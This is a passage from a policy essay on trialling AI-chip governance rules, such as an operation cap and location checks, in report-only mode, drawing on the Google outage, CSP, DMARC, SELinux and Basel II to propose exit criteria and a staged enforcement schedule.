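Gmail, YouTube and many other services failed for 47 minutes. Google said the problem was "immediately clear as the new quotas took effect", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*. The outage also disrupted companies that had no part in the quota change. GitLab had trouble with mail processing, job logs and file attachments because about 15% of requests to Google's storage service ran into problems, according to its *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available*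 (2020).

Unlike a grace period, a report-only trial records verdicts for somebody to read. A daily entry showing a quota cut for one of Google's busiest services might well have exposed the error in October. But the entry would not have shown that the cut would stop the database from recording changes, or that a security check elsewhere would then lock people out of their email. Engineers would have had to work out those effects themselves or discover them by enforcing the quota somewhere.

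Enforcement can also disrupt the monitoring an operator needs to notice the damage. During Google's outage, nearly all workloads could no longer send measurements to the company's monitoring service, SiliconANGLE reports. An accelerator operator should therefore be able to observe the first days of enforcement without relying on chips or accounts that the rule can block.

Chip licences could produce a similar delay. Suppose chips may run for 90 days without a renewal, and a licence server loses the record of one customer's 5,000 chips on day 10 of a 60-day trial. The chips would stop on day 100, which is 40 days after the trial ended with an empty log. To catch this during the trial, each chip should also record whether it would stop without the grace period. The missed renewal would then appear in the log within a day or so.

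Operators can simulate other rare conditions on a test cluster. They can move the clocks past a licence's expiry date, disconnect the licence server, or feed the rule a count of zero from a busy accelerator. These simulations take little effort and are worth repeating after every update, but they cover only the failures that somebody has thought of. In 2020, Google had safety checks against many kinds of unintended quota changes, but none covered a single service reporting zero load.

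### How people behave when nothing is at stake

People may also change their behaviour once the rule can stop their work, so the log can overcount or undercount the wrongful stops that enforcement would cause. Suppose that 25 of the 40 would-be blocks occur because customers didn't bother to fill in a form that exempts their jobs. With enforcement on, most would fill it in. Suppose also that ten other customers postpone large lawful jobs until after the trial because they don't want a regulator to see them in the log. If the rule would have blocked those jobs too, enforcement would cause about 25 wrongful stops (40 − 25 + 10), not 40. The operator can't calculate this number from the log alone.

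Operators and officials behave differently as well. During a trial, an analyst can wait until next week to review a job the rule would have blocked, because nobody is waiting for the answer. Under enforcement, a customer with 1,000 idle accelerators wants a decision within the hour. The trial may show that analysts classify cases correctly, but not that they can do so at that speed or under pressure from an important customer. Rehearsals with a deadline can test the speed, but the pressure is harder to imitate when everybody knows that no job will be stopped.

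Some developers who intend to break the rule will hold back during the trial, and some may use it to learn the rule's limits without risking their work. Real violations in the log will therefore come disproportionately from people who were careless or didn't know the rule. Independent testers can look for weaknesses before the rule binds, but they may not think of everything a well-funded developer would try.

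The most direct remedy is to find volunteers who accept real enforcement and randomly choose which of their flagged jobs the chips halt. Suppose the rule flags 40 lawful jobs, the chips halt 20 of them, and the halted jobs lose an average of 1,500 GPU-hours more than the 20 that run on. Halting all 40 would then lose about 60,000 GPU-hours. Medical researchers make this kind of comparison after a silent trial, and here it would replace the range of 8,000 to 400,000 GPU-hours with an estimate. With only 20 jobs in each group, one disastrous restart could still shift the average substantially. The comparison also would not fully capture crowding, because the halted jobs may slow down those that run on.

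Volunteers would probably want compensation, and its form affects the result. If the operator refunds every lost GPU-hour, customers have less reason to save checkpoints often or appeal quickly, which raises the measured cost of halts. A fixed payment for taking part avoids this, since customers still bear the cost of each halt, but it will mostly attract customers who expect few halts or can recover from them easily. A company in the fifth month of a training run on 20,000 accelerators is unlikely to accept any payment the operator can offer, so the estimate would leave out the most expensive halts.

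## Deciding when the rule binds, changes or is dropped

Volunteers and test clusters can reduce uncertainty about enforcement, but someone still has to decide on incomplete evidence whether the rule should bind. On many websites, no one ever makes that decision, and their rules stay in report-only mode or disappear.

### Tests that nobody finishes

*Complex Security Policy?*, by Roth, Barron and colleagues, traces how 10,000 popular websites used Content Security Policy (CSP) from 2012 to 2018. The data are headers from the Internet Archive's dated copies of the sites, with at most one copy a day for each site. At some point, 449 of the sites used report-only mode to test restrictions on what their pages could load. The number of these that never enforced any policy is 251 (56%) in the paper's introduction but 233 (52%) in its detailed breakdown. In the breakdown, the other 216 sites enforced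 some kind of policy, but only 130 (29% of the 449) enforced restrictions on content. The remaining 86 used CSP only for simpler purposes, such as making browsers use encrypted connections.

Not all of these tests were failures. A site that started testing late in 2018 had little time to enforce anything before the study ended. Other sites may have learned from the reports that the policy would break their pages, which is a good reason to drop it. AliExpress, an online shop, began testing in September 2015 with a policy that grew to allow 35 sources. In June 2016 it changed the test policy to allow any source, and later it enforced only a rule that upgrades connections to encrypted ones. Archived headers can't show whether a site weighed the evidence and decided against the rule or stopped reading the reports.

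A rule can also be dropped or weakened after enforcement begins. Airbnb began testing CSP in November 2014, started enforcing it on 1 May 2015 and switched it off eight days later. It turned CSP back on that month, but with a policy that accepted scripts from any encrypted source and so gave little protection. In March 2018 Airbnb finally began enforcing a limited list of sources, which it kept.

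The latest figures come from a single day, 13 June 2026. Among 819,002 sites that responded, *Top 1 Million Analysis* (Helme, 2026) found 9,979 with a report-only CSP and 170,057 with an enforced one. It also counted settings for DMARC, a system against forged email. The owner of an internet domain publishes a record that asks other mail servers to do one of three things with messages that fail an authenticity check: deliver them as usual, put them in the junk folder or refuse them. The first setting, "none", is a report-only mode because the owner can still receive reports about the failures. It accounted for 51.4% of 398,597 records.

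Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* (2026) says those domains never left monitor-only mode. Helme founded the company, which sells reporting tools. A count from one day can't support the claim, because some of the domains may have entered that mode only the week before.

Some rules reach enforcement only because their owners have weakened them. HTTP Archive's *Security*, part of a yearly survey of the web, found in 2025 that 92% of sites with a Content Security Policy (CSP) rule for scripts allowed inline scripts, which CSP was originally meant to stop. Browsers ignore that permission in some newer policies, so the share of sites exposed is lower. An administrator can always empty a violation log by allowing everything in it. The criteria for leaving report-only mode therefore have to cover the violations a rule misses as well as the work it wrongly stops.

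### How three other tests ended

The US government set a deadline for the same email setting that half of those domains leave at "none". On 16 October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security issued a binding order to federal agencies. *BOD 18-01*, from the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reproduces the order with guidance. Agencies had 90 days to publish DMARC records, at least in report-only mode, and a year to switch to refusing mail that failed the check. They also had to report their progress every 30 days until they had finished.

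The reports showed agencies which outside services were sending mail in their name, and who was forging it. Proofpoint, an email security company, found that 12.4% of mail from .gov domains was unauthorised around the time the order began. An agency that had immediately refused all mail that failed the checks might have blocked its own payroll notices along with the forgeries.

By January 2018, about 15% of agency domains refused failing mail, according to Proofpoint. On the day of the deadline, the figure was 74%, according to an analysis by Agari, another email security company, published by Fortra (2018). The rise was steep, although the two companies measured different sets of domains and a third, Valimail, had found only half of 1,315 .gov domains compliant a week before the deadline, SecurityWeek reported. In Helme's 2026 count, where most domains had no such order to follow, only 23.4%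 of records called for failing mail to be refused.

The deadline worked least well on the hardest cases, which were domains with live mail systems that a mistake could disrupt. Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* counted 278 domains that had not complied, of which only 28 sent no email. All these figures count settings, so they don't show how much legitimate mail went missing after the switch. The same order also told agencies to disable an old encryption method on their mail servers by February 2018, but that proved so difficult that in September the department suspended the requirement, leaving the rest of the order in force.

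Android moved SELinux from permissive mode to enforcement in three releases. According to *Security Enhancements (SE) for Android* (Smalley, 2014), Android 4.3 introduced SELinux in permissive mode in July 2013. Android 4.4, released on 31 October that year, enforced the rules for four groups of processes that do sensitive system work, such as installing apps. The next major release, 5.0, enforced them for all of more than 60 groups, according to the Android Open Source Project.

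Most of the denials that developers saw came from wrong labels on files or processes, so the rule itself was often sound. Smalley told them that fixing the labels would usually make the other problems go away.

A group whose rules weren't ready stayed in permissive mode in the developers' version of the software. The test ended in the customers' version, where SELinux enforced that group's rules, although they allowed almost everything. Developers tightened the rules once they had dealt with the denials. This kept permissive mode from lingering on customers' phones, but it also meant that a phone could report full enforcement while the rules for some groups blocked very little. A verifier that reads only an accelerator's mode flag could likewise miss that an enforced rule blocks very little, which is one reason it also needs the rule's hash.

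The third test ended in a delay. Basel II, an international banking standard, changed how large banks calculate the capital they must hold against losses. In a trial called QIS-4, 26 US institutions calculated what the new rules would require of them while the old rules stayed in force. For loans to companies, banks and governments, the requirement fell by 22% overall, and half of the institutions reported a fall of more than 30%, according to *QIS 4 Preliminary Change in Minimum Capital Requirements of 26 Participating Institutions*, from the FDIC, a US bank regulator. Results also varied widely between banks. The regulators had planned to publish their proposed rules in the summer of 2005 but decided to study the results first, CFO reported.

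In testimony that November, the FDIC listed four possible explanations: real differences in risk, flaws in the study, banks that weren't ready, or a fault in the rule. These resemble the causes of would-be blocks on a chip, and the regulators found them just as hard to separate. The Federal Reserve (2006) concluded that many factors had contributed, but it could not tell whether the trial had overstated or understated the capital the finished rules would require. It also noted that the economy had been fairly calm at the time. If the regulators had fixed a limit in advance, such as a maximum fall in total capital, they would have known whether to go ahead, though not what had caused the fall.

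### CSET's testing period for location checks

The closest proposal for AI chips comes from CSET, which recommends a testing period before the export-control bureau either mandates a method for locating chips or lets companies choose one. Companies would have few options at first, since only inspections and ping-based checks currently meet CSET's criteria. CSET wants a certified outside organisation to run the ping servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

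Some of the critics' objections to location checks also apply to a testing period. Tech Policy Press argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale because it would take vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. That is a good reason to test before mandating anything, although a small test wouldn't show whether tracking is feasible at scale.

Cost is a weaker objection. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* cites a manager at the chipmaker Infineon who calculated in 2020 that built-in location tracking would raise the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5. An extra $3 would hardly matter on an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The article also quotes a warning that people who want to keep using their chips could easily defeat such technology. A test among cooperative companies wouldn't show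 whether that is true.

Time is the most serious problem. Smuggling continues, and the export-control bureau has very few resources to stop it, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The bureau would presumably have to evaluate the test with the same few staff.

Advance notice also gives buyers time to stockpile. According to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, this is partly why the bureau issued its main chip rules of 2022 and 2023 in a form it could enforce before the public had finished commenting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) did the same, taking effect on 19 November and giving the public 60 days from that date to comment.

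Report-only mode could avoid the stockpiling problem if the bureau required the location mechanism on every exported chip immediately and delayed only the consequences of a failed check. Buyers would then gain nothing by ordering early. The bureau would still lose time against smugglers who already have their chips, but that is true under any rule that applies only to new exports.

### Exit criteria for the operation cap

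Nobody has used the following procedure on accelerators. It applies the lessons of these tests to the operation cap on a fleet of 100,000 accelerators with 30-day licences. As before, nine governments are in control, and the cap needs seven signatures to bind.

The governments publish these exit criteria before the trial begins.

| What the trial measures | Needed for enforcement | What happens otherwise |
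|---|---|---|
| Wrong "block" verdicts on 300 test workloads just under the cap | None | Engineers correct the rule and repeat the test |
| Wrong "allow" verdicts on 300 test workloads just over the cap | None | Engineers correct the rule and repeat the test |
| Planted log tests that reach the verifier | All 44 | The operator repairs the reporting and repeats the tests |
| Checks that end in "no verdict" | Under 0.1% | Engineers find the cause before the trial goes on |
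| Slowdown compared with similar jobs | Under 0.5% | The cap is dropped if a second version is also too slow |
| Would-be blocks whose cause analysts have established | All | The cap stays in report-only mode until the deadline |
| Time that the final version has run on the whole fleet | At least 30 days | The trial continues, within the limit on renewals |

The test workloads are necessary because real ones near the cap are rare. A workload that reaches even a third of the cap occupies 20,000 accelerators for 48 days, so the whole fleet could finish only about six of them in 60 days. Engineers make the test workloads from real ones picked at random, together with any jobs that share a model with them. They scale up the recorded operation counts until the correct totals fall just under or just over the cap, then feed these logs to the rule. This preserves how customers share models and devices,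 which is where the faulty cap went wrong. It also takes almost no computing time because nobody repeats the training.

With no errors in 300 cases, each error rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. This bound holds only for workloads like those the engineers sampled. A customer who arrives next year and combines models in an unusual way could still run into a bug.

The governments also need to settle exemptions in advance. Microsoft advises App Control administrators to use well-defined, objective criteria for exceptions, because people are then more willing to accept the policy. For the operation cap, the governments mainly need to decide how to treat models that pass 10^26 operations during the trial. One option is to let owners keep using and adapting these models but block any further training above a small allowance, such as 10^24 operations.

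### The deadline and the default

A trial also needs a date by which somebody must decide, and a default that applies if nobody does. When a federal agency missed the email deadline, its mail was still delivered as before. An accelerator could apply the default automatically, so the choice of default matters more for chips than it did for email.

If the default is to enforce, opponents can't defeat the rule by stalling, and operators have a reason to report faults early. This default suits a rule that guards against an urgent danger and whose mistakes are easy to reverse. But a faulty rule could start halting jobs because an official was late. Governments that would accept a trial but not yet a binding cap might also refuse to take part.

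If the rule lapses by default, no job halts unless somebody has approved the rule. Its supporters then have to finish the analysis on time, but its opponents benefit from delay. A lapse date also removes rules that nobody intends to enforce. The export-control bureau never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier set of chip controls, and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. It formally did so 18 months later, in its November rule.

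Renewal gives engineers more time when large workloads are scarce or a bug has delayed them by several weeks. But if renewal is the permanent default, tests never end. The report-only modes of CSP and DMARC effectively work this way, since they stay in place until somebody changes them.

For a first cap on accelerators, allowing one renewal of at most 60 days and then a lapse seems most defensible, because nobody has yet seen how enforcement affects a large training run. A lapse need not leave the chips without rules. Aarne and Petrie propose a baseline set of rules for flexHEG devices to fall back on, and a way to keep existing rules in force longer when the governments disagree about new ones.

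A lapse would let any three of the nine governments end a successful trial by withholding their signatures. To prevent this, seven governments could sign the instruction to enforce before the trial begins. The accelerators would accept it only with a certificate, issued before the deadline, that the cap has met its exit criteria. The governments would then argue about the criteria at the start, before anyone knows whose jobs the cap will flag. Governments that wanted to see the results before committing might stay out.

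### Who decides

One named official, with a deputy, should issue the certificate. A committee could easily let the deadline pass if each member assumes that someone else has read the log.

The official who decides whether the rule binds, changes or is dropped shouldn't be the rule's author or work for the operator. The author may be too quick to blame an awkward would-be block on a bug that the engineers have since fixed, and the operator bears the losses from every wrongful stop.

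The official can be barred from approving the cap if it fails any of the criteria, but still allowed to refuse it if it meets them all. To refuse it in that case, the official would have to publish reasons, and the trial would have to have exposed a problem that the criteria didn't cover. For example, the cap might give correct verdicts throughout the trial while developers train equally capable models with fewer operations.

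### From silent trial to full enforcement

| Days | Stage |
|---|---|
| 0–30 | Accelerators install the trial version as their licences renew |
| 30–90 | Silent observation, in which only analysts see the verdicts |
| 90–120 | Warnings, in which customers also see the verdicts on their own jobs |
| 120–130 | Decision; the cap lapses after day 130 without a certificate or a renewal |
| 130–160 | Enforcement on 10,000 accelerators |
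| 160–190 | Enforcement on the other 90,000 as their licences renew |

Suppose 1,000 workloads run during the silent stage and the cap flags eight. Seven are the adaptations that the faulty rule pools. The eighth is a training run on 50,000 accelerators that starts on day 30 and passes the cap on day 88.

An analyst discovers the pooling bug on day 60, and engineers release a corrected version the same day. The last accelerators install it on day 90. Because the final version must run on the whole fleet for 30 days, the official renews the trial, and every later date moves back by 30 days. The drawback is that the fleet can perform another 10^26 operations during the delay. The corrected version makes no errors on the 600 test workloads.

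Warnings now begin on day 120. Each one gives the verdict, the planned date of enforcement and an address for objections. The owner of the large run replies that a regulator approved the run months ago. The approval is genuine, but nobody had entered it in the list that the accelerators check. No analyst could have learned this from the operation counts. The operator adds the approval and searches the regulator's records for other missing approvals. Microsoft tells administrators to expect more requests for help as a policy spreads. An operator should likewise have staff ready to answer objections before it sends the first warning.

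The official issues the certificate on day 158, two days before the new deadline, and enforcement starts on 10,000 accelerators on day 160. Email offers a model for the gradual start, because DMARC lets a domain owner apply the policy to a chosen percentage of failing messages. CISA's guidance cites a 13-step schedule from Google that begins by monitoring everything, then sends 1% of failing messages to the junk folder and raises that share to 100%, and finally refuses 1% and raises that share to 100%. On accelerators, the operator has to apply the rule to whole jobs instead of individual devices, since a few halted devices can stall all the others.

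The first 10,000 accelerators probably won't halt any real workloads. In 30 days they can perform only about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the cap, so only a workload that arrives with a large operation count could reach it. The operator therefore has to test halts and releases on dummy workloads. If a halt or a release fails, these accelerators return to report-only mode and the other 90,000 wait. If all goes well, the cap binds on the whole fleet by day 220.

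### Testing later changes

The rule will keep changing after that. Each new version needs its own report-only run while the old one stays in force, but a full trial for every change would be unworkable. Airbnb changed its enforced policy 222 times between May 2015 and December 2017, about once every four days, though these changes only added or removed the hashes of individual scripts. The length of each trial can therefore depend on what the change could break.

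| Change to the operation cap | Length of the new report-only run |
|---|---|
| A new entry in the list of approved workloads | One day, on a small group of accelerators |
| A lower cap, from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 | A replay of old logs, then 30 silent days and 30 days of warnings |
| New code for grouping jobs into workloads | The full procedure |

Even a new list entry needs a day of testing, because a policy with blank fields crashed Google's request checks in June 2025. For the lower cap, warnings matter more than silent observation, because the code is unchanged but the rule now applies to developers who have never had to think about it.

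If the cap is halting lawful jobs, the operator can't wait 30 days to find out whether a correction works. The emergency power to return a rule to report-only mode for 72 hours lets the halted jobs resume while the corrected version runs on the same accelerators. Engineers can then compare the two versions' verdicts on those jobs. If the correction isn't ready after 72 hours, the governments have to choose between extending the suspension and letting the faulty version bind again.
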